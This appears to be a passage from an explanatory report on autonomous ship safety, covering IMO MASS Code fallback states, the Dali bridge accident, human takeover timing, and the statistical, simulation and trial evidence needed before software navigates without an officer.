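Even a good explanation takes a supervisor time to read, so the ship needs a fallback that keeps it safe in the meantime. The fallback also has to work if nobody answers the alarm, or if the fault that raised the alarm has cut the ship off from its operator.

### From degraded state to contingency plan

The MASS Code describes a sequence of states. The ship in fog described at the start went through the first two, and a third failure would take it to the end:

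| Stage | What has happened | What the ship does |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | Fog puts the cameras outside their design domain, but the operational envelope allows navigation by radar | Slows down and carries on |
| Fallback state | The radar fails, and the ship can't stay within its envelope | Stops and holds position with its thrusters |
| Contingency plan | A thruster fails, and the current carries the ship towards a shoal | Drops anchor, calls for tugs and warns nearby ships |

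IMO wants people to receive an alert if the ship cannot enter its fallback state. One provision on system design uses "fallback state" to mean running at reduced performance, which is called a degraded state elsewhere in the Code. An inspector would do better to follow the definitions, because a ship in a degraded state may continue its voyage, while a ship in fallback has left the conditions it can safely work in.

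The fallback sequence starts only if the system detects that something is wrong. IMO says that each system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain. Royal Majesty's autopilot could not detect that its GPS positions had become estimates. A modern ship with the same limitation would never enter its fallback, however well its designers had planned the sequence.

### The tests a fallback has to pass

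Section 8.4 of the Code sets out what a fallback must achieve:

- **Predefined.** Designers specify in advance what triggers the fallback, what the ship then does and how it recovers. A record attached to the ship's safety certificate lists each fallback state and, if there are several, the order in which the ship tries them.
- **Testable.** Somebody must be able to test both entry and recovery. Simulation can be part of this but should not replace full-scale trials.
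- **Announced.** The ship can notify its crew and remote operators when it is entering a fallback state and while it remains in one.
- **Safe enough.** The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and stop the situation from getting worse. Being in the fallback state should not create an intolerable risk.

If the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback available at any time. Two fallbacks that both need the same electrical supply would not be independent.

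The last test is the hardest to apply. IMO defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which leaves the flag state to decide what it will tolerate. The test is still stricter than the comparable minimal risk condition in road transport, which is the least risky state a vehicle can reach in the circumstances. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites work by Stolte and colleagues pointing out that this state is not safe if its risk still exceeds the accepted level, as it may. A car that stops in the fast lane because it can't reach the hard shoulder has reached its minimal risk condition, but its passengers are still in danger. Under the Code, even a ship's best available option can fail the test.

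### Six possible fallbacks

No single response is safe everywhere:

| Fallback | Where it can work | Where it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Open water, especially near fixed dangers | Heavy traffic with a ship close astern; a storm, if the ship becomes too slow to steer |
| Hold position | Calm water with room around the ship | A narrow channel, where it blocks other ships; a storm or a blackout, when the thrusters can't hold it |
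| Anchor | Shallow water away from traffic | Deep water, busy channels, and above cables or pipelines; a storm, if the anchor drags |
| Keep course and speed | An empty ocean, or while another ship is giving way | Before a bend in a channel, or towards a ship it must avoid |
| Return the way it came | When the weather or data link is worse ahead | A one-way traffic lane, or a channel too narrow to turn in; impossible without power |
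| Hand over to a person | When somebody is ready and has enough time | A lost link, a crew asleep, or a danger seconds away |

A ship cannot always stop, so Christensen and colleagues reject the assumption in some research on robots that a machine can freeze until a person takes over. Their harbour prototype could instead hold position or take a short, cautious path.

Slowing or stopping can also conflict with the COLREGs. If the westbound ship in the crossing encounter slowed because of a camera fault, it would break its duty to hold its course and speed, and the northbound crew's plan to pass behind it might no longer work. The Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, so the other crew need not make special allowance for a ship whose software has reached its limits. The COLREGs provide signals for a ship that cannot manoeuvre because of exceptional circumstances,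 and most other ships must keep clear of it. But a ship that has stopped because its software cannot identify an object may still have a working engine and rudder, so it is doubtful whether it may display those signals.

Handing over to a person does not by itself make the ship safe. As Porathe argued, the ship also needs an action of its own while it waits for the person to respond, which means one of the other five actions.

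The right fallback therefore changes during a voyage, and in some phases every option is bad. A coastal ship might keep its course for a few minutes in open water, anchor if the fault occurs just outside the port, and continue slowly to a wider basin if it is already in the channel. IMO expects the ship's documents to define when the ship enters a fallback in each phase.

### The Dali: a crew with no safe option

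The container ship Dali reached such a point in Baltimore on 26 March 2024. The ship was 300 metres long and had 23 people on board, including two pilots. It was leaving port at night when it lost power, and it hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and killed six highway workers. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) reconstructs the last four minutes:

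| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 min 9 s | A loose wire cuts the low-voltage power. The steering pumps stop, with the ship about 975 metres from the bridge at 8.9 knots |
| 4 min 1 s | The main engine shuts down because its cooling pump has no power |
| 3 min 11 s | The electrician restores power by hand, and the senior pilot phones to have the bridge closed |
| 2 min 31 s | The pilot calls for tugs |
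| 2 min 7 s | The pilot orders the anchor dropped, and two seconds later the power fails again |
| 1 min 33 s | The electrician restores power again, but the engine is still off |
| 1 min 23 s | The pilot orders full thrust from the bow thruster, which is not running |
| 48 s | Police have stopped all traffic onto the bridge |
| 10 s | The anchor chain starts running out |
| 0 s | The ship hits the pier at 6.4 knots |

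None of the six fallbacks would have saved the bridge. Without its engine the ship lost only 2.5 knots before the impact, so it could neither stop nor turn back. Keeping a straight course failed too, even though the rudder was centred and the ship was within one degree of the channel's direction. A side channel opening on the ship's right made the water pressure uneven on the two sides of the hull, and the bow swung towards a pier only 60 metres outside the channel. At least one steering pump had power for the last three minutes, but at low speed a rudder needs the flow of water from the propeller to work well.

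The bosun, the senior deckhand at the bow, could not release the anchor brake at first. The NTSB found that even an immediate release after the pilot's order would probably have come too late to slow or turn the ship. The bow thruster was ineffective above 5 knots. The nearest tug to respond was three and a half miles away and needed 16 minutes to arrive.

The NTSB concluded that the pilots and bridge team acted in good time, but that their actions were ineffective because the ship lost propulsion so close to the bridge. Neither an officer approving every turn nor a better collision-avoidance planner could have restored propulsion, so the accident is poor evidence for either side of the argument about who should make navigation decisions.

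Simpler automation could have helped a little. The crew had set the circuit breakers to manual, so restoring power took 58 seconds instead of the ten it would have taken on the automatic setting. The 48 seconds saved would only have given the crew more time to try to restart the engine, which might still have failed. An uncrewed ship would need the automatic setting, since nobody would be there to close the breakers.

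The pilot's phone call was the most useful action because it kept drivers off the bridge. Nobody warned the road crew, who might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up. A contingency plan for an autonomous ship should therefore include warning the people in its path as well as trying to control the ship. If the warning depends on a remote operator, it may fail along with the data link. A distress message sent automatically by the ship, using a separate radio and battery, would be more reliable.

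The best chance to prevent the accident came before the ship entered the channel. Dali had lost power twice in port the day before, once because of a fuel pump that did not restart automatically after a power cut. The same pump caused the second blackout under way. Before departure, the master told the pilots the ship was in good working order. The two tugs that had helped it leave the dock let go 17 minutes before the first blackout, as was normal in Baltimore.

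An owner can write this lesson into an autonomous ship's operational envelope. The ship should enter waters where no fallback would work after a loss of power only with extra protection, such as an escort tug or an engine that keeps running when one electrical supply fails. It should not enter them at all after an unexplained blackout. IMO already asks for enough power to keep a ship in its fallback state, and for an anchor that software or a remote operator can release. A flag state can waive this part of the Code, but the tests in section 8.4 apply to every ship under the Code. Power and an anchor will not help if the ship is too close to the danger when the fault occurs.

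### When a ship may leave its fallback

The Dali blackouts also show why recovery needs its own test. After the first blackout, power returned for only about a minute before failing again, because the fuel pump was still off. During that minute, software that checked only whether the lights and steering were back would have wrongly reported that the ship had recovered.

Road engineers face the same problem. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), EU rules require a fully automated vehicle to stay in its minimal risk condition until an operator or self-checks confirm that its cause is gone. But regulations and standards leave most of the procedure open, including what to do about partial failures such as the loss of a backup power supply.

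IMO likewise wants recovery to be predefined and testable, but it does not specify what counts as proof that the fault has gone. Nor does it specify in its fallback provisions whether a person must approve the return to normal operation. Requiring approval would be sensible after an unexplained fault, since a ship holding position safely usually has time to wait for it. In a channel, waiting might be dangerous, so designers would have to decide beforehand which faults the ship may clear by itself.

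### How much time the fallback has to buy

Whether a fallback is adequate depends on who will take over and how far away the danger is. The condition is

time the fallback keeps the ship safe > time to notice + understand + decide + manoeuvre.

A ship takes time to move clear of danger after someone orders a turn, so the fallback has to leave enough room for the manoeuvre to take effect.

At 12 knots a ship covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds and one nautical mile in five minutes. Two ships meeting head-on at that speed close at 24 knots, so they cover a gap of two nautical miles in five minutes.

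The takeover studies described earlier suggest about 20 seconds for somebody already at the controls to take over, and an average of 2.9 minutes for a master called to the bridge in an emergency, with ten minutes as the slowest answer. If noticing the alarm takes ten seconds, deciding takes 20 and the manoeuvre takes three minutes, all invented figures, the totals are:

| Person taking over | Total time | Distance one ship covers at 12 knots | Distance two ships close head-on |
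|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at the controls | 3 min 50 s | 0.8 miles | 1.5 miles |
| Master called to the bridge, average | 6 min 24 s | 1.3 miles | 2.6 miles |
| Master called to the bridge, slowest | 13 min 30 s | 2.7 miles | 5.4 miles |

Suppose the fallback is to keep course and speed, and the channel bends one mile ahead. The ship will reach the bend in five minutes. An operator at the controls has 70 seconds to spare, while the average master arrives too late to complete the turn. Whether the fallback is safe therefore depends on who responds, and a flag state can't approve it properly without knowing who is supposed to.

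Slowing down gains less time against other ships than against fixed dangers. A ship that drops from 12 knots to 4 takes 15 minutes instead of five to cover a mile. But if another ship is approaching head-on at 12 knots, the two still close at 16 knots, and a two-mile gap lasts seven and a half minutes. Even if the first ship stopped completely, the gap would last only ten minutes. These figures also assume that the ship loses speed at once, whereas a large cargo ship keeps moving for a long time after its engine stops. In traffic, the fallback may need to include a turn as well as a reduction in speed.

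Owners can leave the operator more time to act by putting the operator closer to the controls or by making the ship raise the alarm earlier, while it is still within its operational envelope. The Code's early alert for a system nearing its limits helps when fog is gathering, but not when a wire comes loose without warning. To cope with a sudden fault, the ship must already have enough sea room when it happens.

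### When the data link fails

If the ship loses its link to shore, it can no longer hand over control to an operator there. Its response should depend on what the operator was doing. If the operator was steering, nobody is now in control and the ship must act at once. If the software was already avoiding collisions under supervision, it can continue for a while, though nobody can correct its mistakes.

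Under the IMO Code, the link to remote operators should keep its full capacity after any single failure, the ship's machinery should tolerate losing the link, and the ship should enter a fallback state "when necessary". A short interruption could therefore count as a degraded state. A longer one is harder to justify on an uncrewed ship, because IMO also wants people to be able to take over at all times, which they can't do while the link is down.

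The designers have to choose how long the ship waits after losing its signal before it slows down. At 12 knots, a ship that waits a minute covers 370 metres with no one able to override it, but if it reacts after two seconds, brief signal losses could make it slow down repeatedly in front of other ships. A short wait near the coast and a longer one in open water would be reasonable, provided the software can handle the traffic alone in the meantime.

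*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a remote operator loses the link to a crewless ship just as they are about to change its course or speed to avoid a crewed vessel. The ship detects the failure and switches to autonomous operation, but it does not follow the COLREGs as the other crew expects. The ships collide and several members of that crew die. The switch to autonomous operation worked, but the software took over during an encounter that was already dangerous.

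Ships could reduce this danger by running their collision-avoidance software continuously while an operator steers, so that it has a manoeuvre ready when the link fails. The operator could also send an instruction in advance, such as "if we lose contact, turn to starboard and pass behind the tanker", and update it as the traffic changes.

The ship also can't meet the requirement to notify remote operators if its link to them is dead. But if the fallback is predefined, the operators know what the ship should be doing and can warn other ships or the coastguard. Position broadcasts may help too. Dali's AIS kept transmitting through the blackout, even though its voyage data recorder stopped recording speed, steering and other ship data.

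In a hostile takeover of the control centre, unlike an ordinary fault, the link still works but the ship should stop following commands sent over it. IMO calls for a separate means of isolating the centre, after which the ship enters a fallback state or somebody takes control from another secure location. This protection is hard to reconcile with the requirement for an immediate override, because extra identity checks make it harder for an attacker to seize the ship but could also delay a genuine master trying to prevent a collision.

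### One fault, several ships

An operator has much less time for each ship when several need rescuing at once. Test cases that DNV described for the European Maritime Safety Agency include a remotely supervised fleet of three identical cargo ships and another of ten identical small ferries. Identical ships are cheaper to build and easier to learn, but a faulty software update could affect all of them within minutes. Satellite jamming or a failure at the control centre could affect a fleet just as quickly, even if its ships were very different.

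Suppose six ships, each making 12 knots, enter a fallback together. The operator needs two minutes per ship to understand the situation and decide what to do. The sixth ship waits ten minutes before the operator even looks at it, and would travel two miles in that time if its fallback were to keep going. With ten seconds to notice the alarm and three minutes for the manoeuvre, its fallback has to last

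10 seconds + 6 × 2 minutes + 3 minutes ≈ 15 minutes.

For one ship, the same calculation gives just over five minutes. An owner who tested the fallback with one fault at a time would approve a system that fails when the operator is busiest.

Under the Code, risk assessments should cover foreseeable events that affect more than one system, and protection against those events should come mainly from independent measures. A fault at the remote operations centre should not put ships in an unsafe state. If an owner adds a second ship to a centre approved for one, the flag state may need to review the approval. Operators should also be able to pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation, but this helps only if somebody competent is free there. During widespread jamming, the neighbouring operators may have the same problem.

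Fallbacks that are safe for one ship can interfere with each other when several ships use them at once. If three ships in the same approach channel all stop, the first may block the second, and the third may have no room to stop behind them. Giving each ship a different waiting area and installing updates on one ship at a time would both help. The owner should test the whole fleet with a shared fault, including the case where the operator reaches the ship in most danger last.

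## What evidence would justify taking people out of a decision

Fallback tests show whether a ship copes when its systems reach their limits. Before a flag state lets software decide without a person, it also needs to know how often the software goes wrong while everything seems to be working. Paragraph 6.2 of IMO's Code sets the standard as the level of safety, security and environmental protection "that is expected of a conventional ship". It gives no number and leaves the applicant and the flag state to agree on criteria for each ship.

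### How safe a conventional ship is

The first difficulty is deciding which conventional ships to compare the software with. They include ships like NCL Salten, where the officer alone on the bridge was asleep. If the standard is the average of all ships, software could meet it and still be more dangerous than a well-rested crew on a well-run ship.

Published accident rates are also hard to use because most of the events they count have little to do with avoiding other ships. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* includes all reported casualties and incidents. It gives an average of 131 a year per 1,000 EU ships between 2015 and 2024, or about one per ship every eight years. In the UK's figures for 2025, reported in Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents*, 907 vessels were involved in incidents. There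 were 376 cases of damaged or lost equipment and 222 of injury, but only 67 collisions.

If about 7% of incidents are collisions, as in the UK, EMSA's figure implies about ten collisions a year per 1,000 ships, or one per 100 ship-years. (A ship-year is one ship operating for one year.) The worst accidents are rarer. Maritime Cyprus' *EMSA annual overview of marine casualties and incidents 2023 publication* (2023) reports that 2,701 ships were involved in casualties and incidents in 2022, and that 44 casualties were "very serious", meaning that a ship was lost, somebody died or the environment suffered severe damage. That suggests about one very serious casualty per 500 ship-years. Both estimates mix different fleets and ways of counting, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

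Even EMSA's basic figure depends on the edition. The 2023 edition gave an annual average of 115 incidents per 1,000 ships for 2014 to 2022, while a later edition gave 131 for 2015 to 2024. The two periods share eight years, and the highest annual figure in the later edition is 139, so adding 2023 and 2024 cannot explain the increase. EMSA must have revised its older figures or changed how it counts. A fleet of autonomous ships with 120 incidents per 1,000 ships would look worse than conventional ships under the 2023 edition but better under the later one.

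The standard can also change because ships actually become safer. Eliopoulou, Alissafaki and Papanikolaou (2023), in *Statistical Analysis of Accidents and Review of Safety Level of Passenger Ships*, studied accidents from 2000 to 2021 and found that serious ones had become considerably less frequent in the last decade. The Code does not cover passenger ships, but if cargo ships improve in the same way, a system that matched them in 2020 might fall short in 2030.

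The comparison also has to cover the same waters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that conventional ships have one collision per 100 ship-years, spend 60% of their time in the open ocean and have 5% of their collisions there. Their rate in the open ocean is then

0.01 × 0.05 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.0008,

or one collision per 1,200 years of ocean sailing. A system that works only in the ocean and has one collision every 500 years would look five times safer than the average ship. It would in fact be more than twice as dangerous as a conventional ship in the same waters.

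Finally, the comparison depends on which harm is counted. A ship with nobody on board has no crew who could die, so a count of deaths would favour it even if it hit other vessels as often as a crewed ship does. The crew of a fishing boat would care more about the number of collisions.

### Why time at sea cannot settle it

Suppose everybody agreed on a rate. An owner might then hope to prove a system safe by running it until it had a long enough clean record. If accidents happen at random at an average rate of r per ship-year, the chance of having none in T ship-years is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so after T ship-years without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

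r ≈ 3/T.

| Rate to rule out | Ship-years needed with no accident | Ship-years needed with one accident | Time for 4 ships with no accident | Time for 100 ships with no accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 ship-years | 300 | 474 | 75 years | 3 years |
| One per 500 ship-years | 1,500 | 2,370 | 375 years | 15 years |
| One per 1,000 ship-years | 3,000 | 4,740 | 750 years | 30 years |

Japan has four autonomous ships in commercial service. The ship Suzaku made two trial voyages in 2022 that lasted almost 40 hours in total, or 0.0045 ship-years. If it had no accidents in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on its accident rate would be about 660 per ship-year, or nearly two a day.

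A flag state that relied on clean records alone would also reject many systems that could save lives. Suppose the conventional rate is one collision per 100 ship-years, and a new system is twice as safe. Its chance of completing 300 ship-years without a collision is e^(−1.5), or 22%, so it would fail the test nearly four times out of five. Even a system ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

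### What a software update does to the record

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same. If the manufacturer updates the software every three months, a fleet of 100 ships collects only 25 ship-years with each version. If there are no accidents in that time, the upper limit on the version's accident rate is 3/25 per ship-year, or about one accident every eight ship-years. That is roughly EMSA's rate for all incidents, including minor ones.

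The record from before a software update is still useful, since most updates change only part of the software. But combining it with the newer record assumes that the update did no harm, and Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* that the code is so complex that its effects are hard to predict. They work at DNV, which is paid to test such systems. They also note that EU rules on marine equipment require manufacturers to consider design changes but do not explicitly require new software tests.

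The IMO's MASS Code is stricter. It calls for an additional survey after a major modification, which may include a software update that could affect compatibility, security or stability. If the update changes how the ship operates, the applicant should also repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The flag state still has to decide which updates are major, and a one-line change to a planner's scoring rules could matter more than a new display.

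A practical way to carry over some of the old version's record is to run the new version on every encounter the fleet has saved. If it makes the same decision in 9,960 out of 10,000, experts can concentrate on the other 40. This would catch an update that made the ship turn the wrong way in a familiar crossing, but not one that caused problems only in situations the fleet had never met.

Software that keeps learning during service is even harder to assess, because it has no fixed version to test. Vasanthan and colleagues think such systems may need continuous assessment. An owner could avoid the problem by letting the software learn only ashore and releasing each new version as an ordinary update.

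### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulation can produce more encounters in an afternoon than a ship meets in its lifetime, without putting anyone at risk, but there are far too many possible encounters to try them all. Suppose three other ships can each start from ten positions, on ten courses and at five speeds. Each ship then has 500 possible starting states, and the three together have 500³, or 125 million, combinations. At one second per simulation, a single computer would need about four years to run them all, and that excludes any changes in wind, visibility or what the ships do next.

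Vasanthan and colleagues describe a prototype by Pedersen and colleagues that chooses its own tests. One program sets the starting positions, courses and speeds of the ships in an encounter. A simulator runs the encounter with the real collision-avoidance software, and a third program scores the result against the COLREGs and other requirements. The first program uses the scores to create more encounters like the ones the software handled badly. Human testers set up the process, check a sample of the scores and investigate odd results.

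Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft and cars, takes this further. The testing program changes the encounter step by step as it runs. It gains points for causing a collision and loses them for using unlikely events, so it searches for the most plausible way to cause a collision. Vatle and colleagues applied the method to ships in 2024. The attacks by Sitorus and colleagues described earlier, which caused collisions in up to 68 of 100 cases, worked on a similar principle.

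A search like this can prove that a system has a dangerous weakness, which engineers can then try to fix. It can't prove that no weakness remains, since a better search might find one. It also doesn't show how often the failure would happen at sea, so researchers need records of real traffic to estimate that. If a system always fails when three ships form a certain pattern, and that pattern occurs once in 50,000 encounters, the failure may be tolerable under supervision but not on an unmanned bridge.

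Vasanthan and colleagues describe the situations a ship could face as a distribution with a long tail. Some will happen within months of the ship entering service, and testers have to find those first. Others might happen once in 100 years. Testing can stop once the remaining risk is acceptable, but it is hard to know when that is because data are scarcest for the rarest situations.

The simulator can also mislead. If it gives the software the exact position of every ship, it tests the planner but not the cameras and radar, and a small wooden boat is as easy to find as a tanker. This is a good reason for IMO's rule that simulation should not replace full-scale testing.

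### Automatic checks against the COLREGs

When software is tested in millions of simulations, people can examine only a few of the results. Several teams have therefore turned parts of the COLREGs into formulas that a program can use to decide whether the software passed each test. Torben and colleagues combined automated simulation with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when.

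These formulas can give a score as well as a pass or fail. For the rule "always stay at least one mile from the other ship", the score is the smallest distance minus one mile. In the crossing encounter from the start, turning at fifteen minutes gave a closest approach of about 2 miles, which scores about +1. The same turn ten minutes later gave a little under one mile, which scores just below zero. A search program can follow falling scores towards a failure it has not yet found, which it could not do with only a pass or fail.

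The automatic check applies the same standard to every run, however many there are. But engineers chose the one-mile limit, and Vasanthan and colleagues say that phrases such as "ample time" and "good seamanship" are still hard to turn into explicit tests. Woerner's earlier scoring method, which penalises poor manoeuvres, was designed for encounters with a single ship. A system with perfect scores may therefore have followed only the parts of the rules that engineers found easy to write as tests.

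A formal check also depends on its input data. If the tracking software has discarded a boat as a wave, as in the earlier example, the check will show that the ship obeyed every rule, even if it broke one in its encounter with that boat.

### Trials in which the system decides but does not act

Owners can also test software on a real ship without letting it steer. The officer navigates as usual while the system records what it would have done. This tests the sensors in real rain and waves and around real fishing boats, and the system's mistakes harm nobody. An owner with 100 ships, about the number that Seaspan equipped with Orca AI's system, would collect 300 ship-years of these decisions in three years.

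The officer should decide without seeing the system's choice, so that the two decisions are independent. Experts can then compare them without knowing which came from the software. Because the officer can also be wrong, disagreements may reveal bad habits in the crew as well as faults in the system.

The main weakness of this method is that the real encounter follows the officer's decision. If the software would have turned at 8 miles but the officer waited until 5, nobody knows how the other ship would have reacted to the earlier turn. Researchers can simulate that turn, but they have to assume how the other ship would behave. The trial therefore provides strong evidence about what the system detects and what it first decides, but weaker evidence about how the rest of the encounter would go.

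Data from ships at sea cover only the situations those ships happen to meet. Three hundred ship-years will include many crossings but perhaps no burning ship, so testers still need to stage rare hazards, as Christensen and colleagues did with a diver's flag.

### Near misses and interventions

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so tracking them can show a change in safety sooner. Da Luz thinks they may be more informative than routine voyages. Da Luz also wants tests of what happens when command passes between remote operations centres or when an update changes which tasks people do.

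A low number of near misses is reassuring only if close passes are about as likely to end in a collision as before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that conventional ships have 100 close passes for every collision. Software that keeps its distance more consistently might halve the number of close passes. But if the remaining ones involve boats it never detected, one in 20 might end in a collision. The software would then have 50 close passes instead of 100, but two or three collisions instead of one.

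Counting interventions requires similar care. An officer who overrides the system may have prevented an accident or merely preferred a different course. Engineers can use the ship's data to simulate what would have happened without the override. They should count separately the interventions that prevented danger, those that made no difference and those that made matters worse. The raw total is easy to manipulate, as the penalties in Norway's ferry contract show, and it omits errors that the supervisor also missed.

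### Comparison with human crews

The most direct way to apply IMO's standard would be to test officers and software on the same encounters. Vasanthan and colleagues warn that human behaviour is hard to measure, so a baseline is difficult to establish. A bridge simulator at least lets researchers keep the traffic, weather and equipment the same for both.

The number of runs is manageable if the encounters are difficult. Suppose officers make a dangerous choice in 4% of them and the software in 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about 1,140 runs by each. The software's runs take little effort, but the officers' runs, at 25 minutes each, would take about 475 hours, or 60 working days on one simulator. That is a lot for a university but modest for an industry that hopes to take officers off the bridge. Researchers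 would need more runs than this in practice, because one officer's runs are not independent of each other.

Researchers comparing software with human officers would need to recruit officers from ordinary ships, not only volunteers interested in technology, and test some of them in the early hours after a normal working day. Rested officers who know they are in an experiment would set an unrealistically high standard for the software. Testing only them would also miss the dangers of long, quiet watches, which are a large part of the case for using software.

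### Injected faults and takeover drills

All of these tests could be run without a broken component, so IMO wants the plan for testing a ship to also cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, faults in other systems and the fallback states. Engineers do this by causing faults on purpose, for example by shifting the ship's satellite position reading by half a mile, freezing a camera picture or cutting the power to a pump.

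One safe way to gather evidence is hardware-in-the-loop testing, which Tornese and colleagues have used for collision avoidance. The ship's real control equipment runs in a laboratory, connected to a simulated ship and sea. This is a better test than pure simulation because the equipment has its real delays and defects.

Fault injection shows that the ship responds properly to each listed fault on its own. It can't cover every combination, because a system with 40 important components has 780 possible pairs of failures and 9,880 groups of three. It also might not have found the Dali's loose wire, because it tests how the ship responds to a fault, not whether somebody installed the wire properly.

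If the safety case depends on a person, that person needs testing too. In a Norwegian simulator experiment, seven deck officers each supervised an autonomous ship through eight encounters based on real traffic in a fjord. An alert called the officer to the bridge one or two minutes before the ship was due to act, and a chart showed the planned manoeuvre. Experts had decided beforehand that the officer should intervene in four of the encounters and not in the other four.

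The officers did well in simple traffic but less well in complex traffic, and they differed greatly from one another. One intervened in seven of the eight encounters, stopping all four bad decisions but also overriding three good ones. Another intervened only twice, and so missed at least two bad decisions. In one encounter that needed no intervention, five of the seven officers took over.

Seven officers are too few to set a standard for the industry, but an owner could use the same method to test its own crews. The owner should report missed dangers and unnecessary takeovers separately, since an officer who always takes over would never miss a dangerous manoeuvre. It should also run some drills without warning, months into normal service.

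### How the Code lets permission widen

IMO organises the evidence into an approval process with five steps, which may overlap:

| Step | What the applicant does |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Describes how the ship will operate and identifies the most safety-critical functions |
| Preliminary design approval | Completes the risk assessment, divides tasks between people and software, and submits a test plan |
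| Testing | Carries out the simulations, component tests and full-scale trials in the plan |
| Final approval | Shows that the results meet the agreed criteria, after which the ship has its first survey |
| Operation | Keeps to the agreed conditions and repeats parts of the assessment after changes |

During the third step, the flag state may issue a provisional certificate, which lets the ship start work before the full-scale tests. The individual systems must already have passed their tests, and the certificate covers only a stated period and area. During testing, the ship should have extra protection, such as operating in a different mode from the final design. An owner who wants an unmanned bridge can therefore begin with an officer on it.

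IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records some uncertainty about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates. The final Code assigns the job to the flag state, so a country near the test area has no formal role in this part of the Code, even though its fishing crews may share the water with the ship.

The risk assessment should link each hazard to the measures that prevent it or limit the harm, and the test plan should check that those measures work. For the small wooden boat, the measures might be radar, a thermal camera and an officer on call. If the boat gives a weak radar echo and is the same temperature as the sea, the radar and camera may both miss it, and the officer may not receive an alert. Testers could use the assessment to identify this combined failure, but not to determine how often it occurs.

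IMO does not require a particular risk assessment method. A footnote lists several, including RBAT, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool that DNV developed for EMSA. No risk method can replace missing data. If nobody knows how often a camera misses a swimmer, even a well-designed tool will produce a result based on a guess.

Classification societies could supply some of the detail. According to Vasanthan and colleagues, the guidelines of DNV, Korean Register and Bureau Veritas all include the principle that a new design must be at least as safe as a conventional one. But that principle has the same problems as IMO's standard. In *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, IACS, the societies' international association, calls the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships. It says nobody can clearly define the tests without specific requirements for hardware and software. IACS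 is preparing a recommendation on suitable risk assessment methods.

Many existing rules also assume a crew. In 2017, IACS found 191 of its own resolutions that required somebody on board. Most owners will keep a crew for now, so these rules are less of an obstacle to an unmanned bridge than to an unmanned ship.

The Code covers granting permission in more detail than withdrawing it. A certificate lapses if the ship misses a survey, lacks the required endorsement or changes flag, but the Code does not list a series of dangerous manoeuvres as a reason. The flag state may attach operating conditions when it approves the ship. It could use them to specify then which findings would put an officer back in charge, before the owner has a commercial reason to dispute them.

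### The experience-building phase

IMO intends to learn from the voluntary Code before making it binding. In May 2026 its safety committee agreed to an experience-building phase, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. IMO left several items for the next session, including a framework for the phase, a standard reporting form and the design of a database. As of 5 December 2026, that session, MSC 112, has not yet met; it is scheduled for 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

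The official timetable is:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | MSC 112 starts work on the framework |
| 2028 | IMO develops the mandatory Code, using results from the experience-building phase |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory Code enters into force |

Several delegations called the last two dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group kept the 2030 target but accepted that it might have to change. Some members also said that meeting the date should not take priority over the quality of the rules.

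The accident record will not be much help by then. If 50 ships used the Code from July 2026, they would accumulate 75 ship-years by the start of 2028 and 200 by July 2030. Even with no collisions, the upper limits on their collision rate would be one per 25 ship-years and one per 67, both higher than the rough estimate for conventional ships. IMO will have to write the mandatory Code mainly from simulations, trials, near misses and interventions.

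That makes the reporting form unusually important. Japan and One Sea, an industry association, have both proposed standardised reporting, while some members want to avoid a heavy burden. The most useful fields would be easy to collect: the software version, the hours in each mode, the number of encounters, and each intervention, close pass and fallback, with its cause. Without the hours and encounters, IMO would know that ten systems had failed but not whether that was in 1,000 encounters or a million. Owners should also have to report when nothing happened, because if only careful companies report their near misses, their ships will look the most dangerous.

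### One decision from approval to an unmanned bridge

Collision avoidance in the open ocean is a good decision to start with because there is usually time to correct a mistake. Suppose the ore carrier described earlier spends 200 days a year in the open ocean and has two encounters a day that need a decision, or 400 a year. The thresholds below illustrate one way an owner and a flag state could reason.

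Once the system has passed its component tests, a search for failures in simulation, and a trial in which it decides but does not act, it can enter service with an officer approving each manoeuvre. It makes a proposal only after the officer has assessed the traffic and recorded a choice. This keeps the officer in practice and gives experts two independent decisions to compare.

To move on, the owner might need 3,000 encounters in a row in which no proposal was dangerous. By the same calculation as before, the true rate of dangerous proposals would then be below about one in 1,000. Ten ships would take nine months to have that many encounters, compared with seven and a half years for one ship. Most of these encounters would be easy, so the system would also have to handle a separate set of difficult ones in simulation.

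**The officer supervises.** If the system makes one dangerous manoeuvre in 1,000 encounters, each ship could still experience one every two and a half years. That rate is acceptable only if the supervising officer would stop the manoeuvre. Before moving to supervision, the owner should test officers in a simulator with deliberate errors hidden among good manoeuvres. If officers miss many of the errors, the owner should keep requiring them to approve manoeuvres in advance, or improve the system until it needs less help. As the example of the three software versions showed, a long period with a fairly reliable system and an inattentive supervisor could be the most dangerous stage.

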